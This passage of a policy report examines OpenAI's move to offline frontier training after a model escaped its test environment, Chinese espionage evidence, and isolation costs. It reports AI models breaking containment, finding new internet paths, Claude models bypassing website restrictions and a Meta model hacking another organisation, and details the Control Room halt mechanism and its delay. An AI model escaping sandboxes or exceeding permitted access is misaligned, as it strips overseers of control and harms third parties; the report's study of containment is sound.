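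OpenAI published the rules that followed in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes three barriers around frontier training. A sandbox limits what a program can access, a virtual machine separates the program from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Models that have to practise searching the web use stored copies and simulations of it, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models* (2026).

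Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually attack these barriers to find weaknesses. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, lists new paths to the internet among these models' findings. Finding such a path in testing is better than having a model find it during training, but a more capable model may find others that the testers missed.

OpenAI also monitors everything its frontier models do in research. A central system called Control Room can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It works on the servers that run the models, so researchers do not have to build a stop function into each program. The delay occurs because the servers briefly store the result of their last permission check. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The models' output also stops if Control Room fails.

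OpenAI had good reason to want a faster way to stop training jobs. In September, its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." That assumption was wrong, which is a reason to want someone outside OpenAI to check the new arrangement.

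### Compared with classified-grade isolation

OpenAI has disclosed much more about its network than about its buildings, staff or hardware. This section draws partly on OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, a 2024 post on protecting model weights, and on Swipe Insight's summary of it, *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* (2024). OpenAI may have changed the arrangements they describe since then.

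| | Classified-grade isolation | What OpenAI has disclosed | What is publicly unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | An air gap | No live internet access for frontier training; a boundary around the cluster | Whether staff can log in from offices or homes; how data enters and leaves |
| Premises | Guarded and accredited buildings | Research infrastructure built on Microsoft's Azure cloud (2024) | Guards, shielding and rules of entry at the training sites |
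| Staff vetting | Security clearances and continuous vetting | Access according to a person's role (2024) | Background checks; how many people can reach the weights |
| Hardware | Parts vetted for tampering | Virtual machines that separate programs from the hardware | Whether anyone inspects the chips, servers and power equipment |
| Outside inspection | Government approval before use | Outside reports on the July incident; voluntary model testing by American and British institutes | Whether any outsider has tested the offline training environment |

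Even the network may not be fully air-gapped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October that separating data centres from the internet would mean embedding research teams inside them, "in Iowa or wherever else". OpenAI has not announced such a move. Control Room and the monitoring system also have to exchange signals with the clusters. The most likely arrangement is a private network that staff can still reach from elsewhere, somewhat like the outer network in the SL5 Task Force's draft, though the Task Force would also require secured rooms for anyone using it.

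The isolation also ends before a model goes on sale. OpenAI first lets its staff use a new model for ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes this as a major change in risk. From that point, the company relies less on isolation and more on monitoring, automatic filters and the model's training to behave well. The Task Force expected a lab to need SL5 most when its models were doing research inside the company, which is the stage at which OpenAI ends the isolation.

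Outside organisations have examined parts of OpenAI's work. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on the July incident, and the security company CrowdStrike advised on the investigation. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, which have voluntary agreements with OpenAI, have tested its products for security flaws and its safeguards against biological misuse. An inspector who accredits a SCIF, by contrast, examines the building and can refuse to let anyone use it.

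Of the measures Aschenbrenner demanded in 2024, OpenAI has therefore announced something close to one, the air-gapped training cluster.

### Keeping a model in and keeping a spy out

OpenAI built its new barriers to contain models, and only some of them would also hinder a foreign intelligence service. To contain a model, a lab guards against the software inside the cluster and trusts its staff to stop it. Keeping out spies requires the lab to guard against its staff too, as well as suppliers, visitors and anyone else who can reach the network.

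Removing the internet connection helps with both problems. It takes away one way for a hacker to get in and one way for a thief to send the weights out. OpenAI's tests should help too, because a flaw that lets a model escape a virtual machine may be just as useful to a hacker who has broken into one.

But limiting outgoing data, one of RAND's main defences against weight theft, does little to contain a model. A model can still send instructions to an outside computer over a link that is too slow for a thief to copy the weights.

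The 35-second halt has the opposite limitation. It stops a model from producing output, but the weights stay on the storage drives, where an engineer with access could copy them while the model is off. Output also stops whenever Control Room fails, so a saboteur could halt OpenAI's frontier research by disabling that one system. This is still the right design for containment, because the alternative is a model that keeps running with no way to stop it.

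Offline training does not protect algorithmic secrets. Disconnecting a cluster from the internet would not have stopped the hidden audio recorder that an OpenAI employee allegedly installed at the company. Security clearances would not contain a model, because a facility with loyal, vetted staff can still have a badly configured network.

### What the pauses cost

The September pause lasted 11 days and covered training, evaluation and most use of the top models with tools. OpenAI also abandoned the affected training run and planned to start over. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models.

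The disruption over the summer lasted longer than the two-week pause. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed them one at a time. A significant number were still on hold on August 18, as was its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company wrote that the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure.

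OpenAI did say that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it, or about one extra chip for every five. It needs this extra computing power for as long as the monitoring continues, whereas a pause is temporary.

The effects of this move are weak evidence of how classified-grade isolation would affect a lab, because OpenAI has not reported moving its researchers, vetting them more strictly or replacing its hardware. They do show that a lab will accept a noticeable delay to improve security. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says its pause hurt it competitively and that a lab holding back alone can fall behind.

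### What other labs have disclosed

Anthropic acted about two weeks before OpenAI announced its rule, but the change it disclosed was narrower. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company had cut live web access for internal evaluations after its Claude models submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions. This change applies to tests of models and does not commit Anthropic to keeping all training offline.

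Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system during testing by an independent company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. A lab that isolates its own clusters therefore also has to consider the contractors it gives access to, including the risk of theft, because a spy can target a contractor before trying the lab.

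Google DeepMind and Microsoft do not appear to have announced a comparable rule for frontier training by early December 2026. This leaves OpenAI as the only leading American lab with a clear public commitment to offline training, and a single case is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. The other two may isolate some of their training without saying so, since a lab worried about spies has a reason to keep its defences private.

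### The letter from Congress

OpenAI was also under political pressure. On August 10, 29 members of the House of Representatives, all Democrats, wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, about the July incident. The letter, published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), requests the public release of the incident's logs and answers to 23 questions by August 24. Among other things, the members wanted to know:

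- when the models left their test environment, and whether OpenAI or Hugging Face noticed first
- whether anyone had warned the company of the danger
- whether OpenAI was monitoring the test, and whether it monitored such tests by default
- how often in the past year a model had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those cases OpenAI had reported to a government, an affected company or the public
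- which models it had stopped training, and why it considered it safe to resume
- what it still did not know

They also called for hearings, a full investigation and federal safeguards. They described the incident as a matter of national security, but their concern was containment. They did not ask about foreign spies, stolen weights or staff vetting, and they did not propose moving training to a government site.

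A letter from individual members cannot compel a company to answer. OpenAI answered at least part of one question in a technical report published on August 26, where it said the main model was an internal one it had not planned to release. TechSpot also mentions a Senate investigation, which could be harder to ignore if the committee issued a subpoena.

### Choice or pressure

The case for private initiative is fairly strong. OpenAI accepted real delays to train offline, which staff at frontier labs had insisted was nearly infeasible. It was also partly following its own policy, written before the incident. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger, whether or not the company intends to release it. In August, 16 months later, OpenAI judged that its Astra model might have reached that level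 in hacking, and *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1.

Its record with that policy is mixed, however. The House members pointed out that in February 2026 OpenAI released a model it rated as high-risk for cybersecurity without some of the safeguards the framework prescribed, arguing that the model could not act alone for long periods. OpenAI's leaders can also reject recommendations from the internal group that oversees the framework, although a board committee supervises their decisions. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, OpenAI wrote that labs should have to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, the structured arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

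It is also unclear how voluntary the change was. Congress was asking questions while the White House was working out its undisclosed framework with AI companies, and officials may have privately asked for some of these measures.

The claim that a commercial lab will never isolate its training without a legal order now looks wrong. OpenAI's move does not refute the narrower claim that a lab will not do enough against spies, because OpenAI had unusually strong reasons of its own to contain its models. If a model breaks into another company, the victim complains, the press reports it and Congress writes letters. A lab may never find out that a foreign service has copied its weights, however, and much of the harm from that theft falls on the rest of the country.

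Waiting for an incident is also a much worse policy against theft. OpenAI could stop, build better barriers and start a new training run, but it could not have recovered weights that a spy had already copied.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October, OpenAI asked governments to require the developers of frontier models to secure the systems they control, rather than leave security to voluntary action.

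## How strong the evidence is that commercial labs cannot resist Chinese espionage

The proposals for isolation depend on the claim that a private lab cannot keep out a Chinese intelligence service that treats it as a top-priority target. The public evidence ranges from court verdicts to researchers' jokes about their employers. Verdicts and confirmed breaches show that people have stolen secrets from AI companies, mostly without proven help from China. The boldest claims about Chinese penetration come from unnamed insiders and outsiders who are guessing.

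### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft happened at Google, which hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand confidential pages from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then began founding his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

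The files described the data centres where Google trains and runs large models, including its custom AI chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. A rival could have used them to build a better training cluster, but prosecutors do not mention any model's weights in their description of the files.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend the theft to benefit a foreign government, or know that it will. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai and his plans to work with two state-controlled entities. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence and let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction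 for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, and said Ding had at most developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

Ding was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department sanctioned his company and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up investor, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The department used a law that covers significant theft of American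 trade secrets, so the sanctions do not establish the link to the Chinese state that the judge found unproven.

Before the ruling, the case looked like proof of state espionage. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, told the House Select Committee on China in April 2026 that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had sparked the thefts. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) cites the Justice Department's press release for this claim, but the release does not mention any intelligence officers.

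The ruling does not make Google's security look better. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If a disorganized amateur could remove two thousand pages over most of a year, a trained agent could presumably have taken more. Google detected and reported the theft, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out, but only after Ding had taken the files.

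### Breaches that companies or governments have confirmed

In 2023, a hacker got into the channels where OpenAI staff discussed their work and took information about how the company develops its technology. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, counts this as a theft of algorithmic secrets. Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board that year and now leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024 and reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI built its models.

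Microsoft has suffered worse intrusions by state hackers. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read email at about 25 organisations, including the State and Commerce departments. A federal review board later concluded that Microsoft could have prevented this. A few months after the Chinese intrusion, Russian hackers guessed the password of an old test account, read senior executives' email and eventually reached some of the company's source code. Microsoft employs far more security staff than any AI lab, and in 2024 OpenAI's research ran on its cloud. These intrusions are therefore the best public evidence that a large American technology company can fail to keep out a hostile state. However, a server that holds model weights may be easier to protect than an email system, because it doesn't have to accept messages from strangers.

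Attackers can also go through the labs' suppliers. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which provides training data to leading American labs. Toner thinks much of the stolen data could help someone train an advanced model.

A former OpenAI engineer allegedly hid a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room at the company, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that his trial is due to start on January 20, 2027.

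| Incident | What the intruder took or wanted | Link to the Chinese state | Would an air gap around the training cluster have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google, 2022–23 | Data centre designs and software | A judge found the evidence insufficient | No: he copied documents from a network with outside access |
| OpenAI's internal channels, 2023 | Information about methods | OpenAI believed there was none | No: staff discussed the methods elsewhere |
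| Microsoft email, 2023 | Officials' messages | US officials blamed hackers linked to China | No: the target was an email service |
| Mercor, 2026 | Training data | Toner mentions none | No: a supplier held the data |
| OpenAI's conference room (alleged) | Executives' conversations | Prosecutors alleged none | No: the target was a meeting room |

An air gap around the cluster would have stopped none of the five. Wider isolation, with researchers working inside a SCIF and leaving their devices outside, might have stopped three of them: Ding, the hacker in OpenAI's channels and the alleged bugging. That is some support for Aschenbrenner's view that a lab must isolate its people as well as its computers. However, the list contains only discovered incidents, and a careful theft of weights from a training cluster is the kind most likely to be missing.

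### What insiders say

The claim that the labs have already lost their secrets to China rests mostly on anonymous testimony. The Harris brothers of Gladstone AI wrote in 2025 that every leading lab had almost certainly been penetrated, after interviews with people they did not name. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in 2024 that China was probably downloading all of the American labs' research and code every night, but he called this his own assumption and gave no evidence.

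Repetition can make such claims look better supported than they are. Mahmood told the House committee that insiders believe states regularly steal the weights of frontier models. He also repeated a joke among researchers at one lab that it should call itself the leading Chinese AI lab because China was probably spying on everything it did. Both came from Gladstone's report, so his testimony did not add a new source.

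Lab employees are well placed to report weak security. The former OpenAI researcher who told Gladstone about a flaw that exposed the company's most valuable weights could have seen that flaw for himself. But determining whether a foreign intelligence service ever used it would take forensic evidence or intelligence reports, and neither Gladstone nor Mahmood has published any.

### Whether a state has stolen frontier weights

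None of the prosecutions, company disclosures and government statements described here confirms that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier American model by December 2026. In her testimony, Toner divides the labs' secrets into models, algorithms, training data and hardware, and says thieves have already taken secrets from top firms. She cites the OpenAI breach for algorithms, Mercor for data and Ding for hardware, but gives no example for models.

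The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that labs can resist Chinese espionage, because a victim may never notice that someone has copied a file. A company that does notice has reasons to keep quiet, and OpenAI's 2023 breach stayed out of the press for over a year. Intelligence agencies that find out may classify what they know to protect their sources.

Suppose, for illustration, that a state theft of weights would have a 70% chance of staying secret until now. For someone who began with even odds that a theft had happened, the absence of any public report should lower the probability only to about 41%, since 0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.41. If the chance of secrecy were 90%, the probability would fall only to about 47%.

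The behavior of Chinese companies is somewhat better evidence. Mahmood cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have been about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. A company that had each new American model's weights, and could run them, would not be that far behind. It would also have little reason to open thousands of accounts to query the same models, as several Chinese companies have allegedly done. Those companies are therefore unlikely to be routinely using stolen weights. This is weaker evidence about China's intelligence services, which could keep a stolen model for their own use.

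### Distillation is not theft of the weights

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Google researchers introduced the modern form in 2015, and labs use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Their terms of service forbid competitors from distilling the models they pay to use. Toner stresses that distillation can shorten or replace some stages of training, but that nobody can use it to steal a whole model.

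In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published accusations of distillation. Anthropic gave the most detail. It said three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had conducted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million. The average is under 700 exchanges per account, which many honest business customers would exceed, so a lab has to look for patterns across accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers automatically and had used outside routers to disguise their locations.

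Mahmood used these disclosures in his testimony on April 16, arguing that Chinese companies increasingly depended on American models' outputs and that independent research was very unlikely to have kept China so consistently a few months behind. Distillation would explain the lag, because a company cannot copy a model's answers until the model is on sale, but so would having fewer chips or reading American papers as they come out. He also mentioned that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ChatGPT's answers are all over the public internet and any model trained on web pages will have been trained on some of them. Mahmood conceded that it was hard to estimate how much distillation was speeding up Chinese AI.

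A week later, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that he doubted the distilled models' abilities would hold up as American companies got better at detecting distillation.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. It calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*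 (2026) notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. The Associated Press (2026) reported that China rejected the accusations the next day.

A guarded training site would not stop the methods the agencies describe, because they involve questioning models that are already available to customers. The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among their developers. They also went through cloud providers and "transfer stations", which are resellers that hide the customer's location. MiniMax switched its questions to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

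The agencies recommend commercial defences: limiting how quickly accounts can send queries, pooling information about suspicious customers, and secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers. If a lab wrongly suspects a legitimate customer, that customer will unknowingly pay for worse answers. Toner warns more generally that tighter controls would also block legitimate users.

Isolation protects a model that a lab keeps for its own research, because a rival cannot query it and would have to steal the weights to copy it. The case for classified-grade training is therefore much stronger for unreleased models than for the products that Chinese companies are accused of copying.

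### Other explanations of Chinese progress

Toner told the Senate that Chinese AI researchers are innovative and that a policy that assumed otherwise would be mistaken. Based on the public evidence, she thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs kept close to American ones. DeepSeek's work supports her point about innovation. The company published the reinforcement learning method it used for R1, and researchers in other countries adopted it.

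Chinese companies can also learn a great deal from American labs legally, by reading published papers, building on models that anyone may download, and hiring the labs' staff. By one count that Mahmood cites, about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degrees in China. He regards them as a security risk because Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services. But a researcher who goes home for a better job also takes years of experience along, even if no spy is involved. Toner says algorithmic secrets often move between companies and countries in this way. Security clearances and limits on leaving might slow such movement, but an air gap would not.

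The three agencies disagree with Toner about distillation, which they consider central to the Chinese companies' strategy. They wrote five months after she testified and may have seen evidence that she had not, but their executive summary does not estimate how far behind the Chinese models would be without distillation. If the agencies are right, much of China's progress came from models on public sale, which isolation would not have protected. If Toner is right, spying could have played a larger part. She considers several other factors, some of them illegitimate, at least as important as distillation, and she names hacking and insiders among the ways Chinese companies could obtain American secrets. But she does not say how much of China's progress came from any of these, so that progress is poor evidence that spies have been inside American training clusters.

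### An operation that has not happened yet

Aschenbrenner could accept nearly all of this. He wrote in 2024 that Chinese leaders did not yet believe in AGI, and his argument was about what their intelligence services would do once they did. SL5 assumes an attacker with a thousand experts and a billion dollars, far more than the Google Cloud account Ding used. A lab that has survived curious employees, criminals and fraudulent customers has not been tested by an attacker with comparable resources.

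This reply is sound, since past thefts set only a minimum for what China might achieve, and models become more valuable to steal as they improve. But it also makes the claim very hard to test, because a year without known thefts from the labs could not count against it. Supporters of the claim have to rely on attacks against other targets. Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon got into major American broadband providers in 2024, and Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site whose control systems had no internet connection. These cases show that a determined state can break into a well-resourced company or an isolated site. But the Iranian site belonged to a government, so Stuxnet raises as much doubt about the proposed government facilities as about commercial labs.

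I find the argument convincing for the labs as they were in 2024, when even sympathetic outsiders thought their security was weak. It is less convincing for a lab whose weights can be reached only through slow, closely monitored connections, because none of these examples involved such a system.

### What the labs have done since

OpenAI tightened its defences against spying in 2025, a year before it took frontier training off the live internet. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* summarises a Financial Times report that the company had installed fingerprint locks, strengthened physical security at its data centres and enlarged its cybersecurity team. Under a policy called "information tenting", fewer employees could see sensitive projects, and they could discuss them only in certain places. Computers needed approval before they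 could connect to anything outside. That is stricter than ordinary office practice, but the headline is wrong to call the systems air-gapped, because they could still make approved connections.

Wilkins suggests that OpenAI may have been as worried about Meta as about China, since Meta was then offering OpenAI's researchers enormous sums to leave. The motive hardly matters for the locks, but it does matter for the limits on who knows what, because they protect against both spies and employees with outside job offers.

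Anthropic's security chief said in 2023 that he spent almost half his time protecting the file that holds its model's weights. In May 2025 the company began requiring two people to authorise access to the weights. It also began limiting how fast data could leave its systems, a defence RAND had recommended a year earlier.

Outsiders have had little chance to check how well these measures work against spies. Thiergart's 2025 estimate that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3 was informal, and the outside reports on OpenAI's July 2026 incident dealt with how its models got out. A proper assessment would need a team using a state's methods to try to steal the weights.

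Anthropic's 2025 security policy covered attacks by criminal groups and most insiders, but explicitly excluded state programmes that targeted the company specifically. This is better evidence than anything Gladstone's anonymous witnesses said about penetration, because a leading lab said publicly that it had not yet set out to stop the attacker Aschenbrenner feared.

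## What isolation would cost in money, time and research speed

None of the main proposals for isolated training contains an itemised budget. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to provide trillions of dollars, Harris and Harris thought a national project would cost significantly more than $300 billion a year, and Nevo put full-scale SL5 data centres at "tens of billions". The totals differ mainly because they cover different things, from mobilising a whole industry to a few buildings. Anyone arguing about isolation needs to know the price of securing a cluster, but none of the proposals separates it from the price of the cluster itself. Public figures for data centres and SCIFs allow a rough estimate.

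### The price of a cluster

The Harris brothers took their $300 billion figure from forecasts of hyperscalers' infrastructure spending in 2025, most of it for AI. They calculated that this was almost 20% of federal discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year, which includes defence but not Social Security, Medicare or interest on the debt.

The companies' spending has since more than doubled. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists plans for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Together these come to as much as $740 billion, about 39% of annual federal discretionary spending of roughly $1.9 trillion.

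Congress could not easily take over spending on that scale, which supports the Harris brothers' view that private investors would have to keep paying. But the comparison greatly overstates the cost of isolation. The $740 billion also pays for ordinary cloud services, data centres in other countries and chips used to answer customers' questions, and the companies will spend it whether or not anyone isolates a training run.

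Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for chips and other computing hardware. A one-gigawatt site would therefore cost more than the entire Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion at the time, or some $35 billion in today's money. A site with Nvidia's latest generation of chips would cost slightly more, at $47 billion per gigawatt by Foxconn's estimate (Wccftech, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*).

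If a gigawatt means all the power a site draws, including cooling, each gigawatt costs closer to $30 billion. The 3 to 5 gigawatts that the Harris brothers imagined in one place would therefore cost about $90 billion to $150 billion over several years, which is at most a fifth of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. At the same rate, $60 billion would buy two gigawatts of ordinary data centre, so Nevo's "tens of billions" is probably mostly the price of the computers rather than the security.

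### What the security adds

SCIFs are expensive office space. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts larger ones at around $500 per square foot and small or complicated ones at more than $1,000. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000. These prices cover the whole room, including the parts that any office would need.

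For the extra cost alone, the best public guide is an old worksheet from the US Army Corps of Engineers, USACE's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012). It expired in 2014, but the method is clear. A planner starts with the price of an ordinary office building and adds multiples of that price for each requirement. A very large SCIF in the United States would add:

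- 0.3 for the basic construction standard (small SCIFs add 0.6)
- 1.0 for shielding against stray emissions, or 0.3 for soundproofing without shielding
- 0.1 for the effect on labour costs
- up to 1.3 for security staff to supervise the construction, if the threat is severe

The extra costs total 2.7 times the price of the office itself. A large part of this is supervising the builders, which costs $1.7 million in the Corps' worked example of a 7,500-square-foot SCIF inside an army headquarters, compared with $1.5 million for the special construction.

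Suppose a site with one gigawatt of servers has 4 million square feet of floor space, about as much as OpenAI's Abilene campus, and all of it must meet the SCIF standard with full shielding. At the Corps' sample office price of $252 per square foot, the extra cost is $2.7 billion. Doubling that figure to account for the rise in construction prices since 2012 gives about $5.5 billion. Plante Moran's $500 per square foot gives $2 billion. On these assumptions, SCIF construction would add about 5% to 12% to the cost of a $44 billion cluster.

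The estimate could be too high or too low. Thiergart and colleagues would put shielded enclosures around the racks that hold the weights, which could be cheaper than shielding a whole building. But a data hall has far more cooling pipes and power cables passing through its walls than an office does, and each one could let signals leak out. Nobody has much experience with projects this large, and a former cyber operative told the Harris brothers that he did not know of any "ultra-secure projects that would be this size".

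The cost of the chips is more uncertain than the cost of the building. Thiergart and colleagues want processors that resist physical tampering, encrypt the data they exchange and prevent the host server from accessing their memory. Each 10% that these features add to the hardware price would add $3 billion per gigawatt. Most of the cost of a new chip is in its design, so a secure chip that every lab bought would cost much less per unit than one made for a single government site.

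Guards would add little to the cost of a large AI data centre. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, including a share of the construction and hardware costs. A thousand security staff at $200,000 each would add $200 million, or a little over 2%. Monitoring the models by computer could cost considerably more. The system OpenAI uses to monitor its own models needs about a fifth as much computing power as the models themselves.

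Leaving hardware idle could cost more than building the secure facility. Most of the $8.5 billion is for equipment that loses value even when nobody uses it. Plante Moran says accreditation usually takes six to 18 months, on top of planning and construction. If the chips were already installed, waiting for accreditation would waste roughly $4 billion to $12 billion.

A sensible builder would have the chips delivered after approval, but the site would then start work late. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. If the cost rises in proportion to size, a one-gigawatt site would lose more than $5 billion, about as much as the high estimate for SCIF construction. A government could therefore start reducing the cost of isolation by hiring more accreditors to speed up approval.

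### Lost sales

A lab that isolated only training could still sell the model, so it would lose less income than one that also isolated inference, as Aschenbrenner wanted.

A lab that isolated both and ran one gigawatt of servers would need $8.5 billion a year from somewhere else to keep them running. With five gigawatts, it would need more than $40 billion a year. Investors might pay for a year or two if they expected the research to produce something valuable. After that, the lab would probably need a government contract.

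Selling an older model would recover some of the money. The loss would be the difference between what customers pay for the best model and what they pay for the second best, which is small when the two are similarly capable. It would grow quickly if competitors kept releasing their newest models. A rule that held back every American lab equally would remove the disadvantage against domestic competitors, but customers could still turn to Chinese models, some of which anyone can download. The rule might therefore give Chinese companies more customers even if it protected American secrets.

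A lab gives up less by keeping its model to itself if distillation would have erased its advantage within months anyway.

### Waiting for a new site

The large American data centres that Epoch AI tracks take between one and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power. The shortest time is a projection by Elon Musk's xAI for its Colossus 2 site. Epoch AI counts from when workers visibly begin clearing land or building, so these times exclude design work and earlier negotiations.

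Supplying a site with electricity can take longer than constructing the building. Energy specialists told the Harris brothers that a new gas plant of several hundred megawatts normally takes five to seven years, though builders could finish one in just over two if permits and parts arrived promptly. A secure site would face these delays and others of its own. According to Plante Moran, everyone who helps build a SCIF must be an American citizen, and some need clearances. Large data centres already compete for electricians, and this rule would reduce the number available.

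Delay matters because the largest sites are growing so fast. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, a site that set the record when construction finished would have 55% of the record capacity after a six-month accreditation, or 17% after an 18-month one.

The government could plan for this growth by building a larger site, at a higher price. It could also open the site in stages, as companies do. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater data centre to start operating in March 2026, 18 months before the whole site would be ready. An accrediting official could likewise approve one building at a time. The growth may also slow, because hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow during 2026, according to Epoch AI.

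A lab can create an air gap at an existing site. OpenAI announced that it had resumed training without live internet access about a month after it stopped its most capable models. A lab that disconnects its current systems could reduce the risk to its weights within weeks, rather than leaving them exposed for years while it waits for an ideal building.

### How isolation slows researchers

Much of the slowdown would come from small delays repeated many times a day. For example, under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, only tested and signed code may enter a weight enclave. Suppose a researcher normally changes an experiment five times a day. If each change needed a two-hour approval, the researcher could make at most four changes in an eight-hour day, even if the experiment took no time to run. A ten-minute automatic check would barely slow the work.

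The delays would affect some kinds of research more than others. Researchers can try new training methods on small models in the outer network, where the rules are looser. But the draft lists mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, among the work that needs an enclave, and much of that research aims to make models safer. A badly run enclave could therefore slow safety research more than research that makes models more capable, which is the opposite of what most advocates of isolation want.

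Tools are another source of delay. Programmers rely on outside software libraries, documentation and AI assistants, which staff have to inspect and copy before anyone can use them behind an air gap. AI labs could run their own assistants inside the network but would still have to negotiate with other companies for every other product. Secured rooms would also end most work from home, and the draft requires two people to be present, so a researcher could not come in alone at night to restart a failed experiment.

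There seem to be no published measurements of how much an air gap slows software or AI research. The closest public evidence is poor. The defence official who worked much faster with Claude at home was comparing it with an unclassified government platform, not an air-gapped one. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted 25 days in total, or about 7% of a year, but neither stopped all the company's research, and a pause shows little about the speed of work after it ends.

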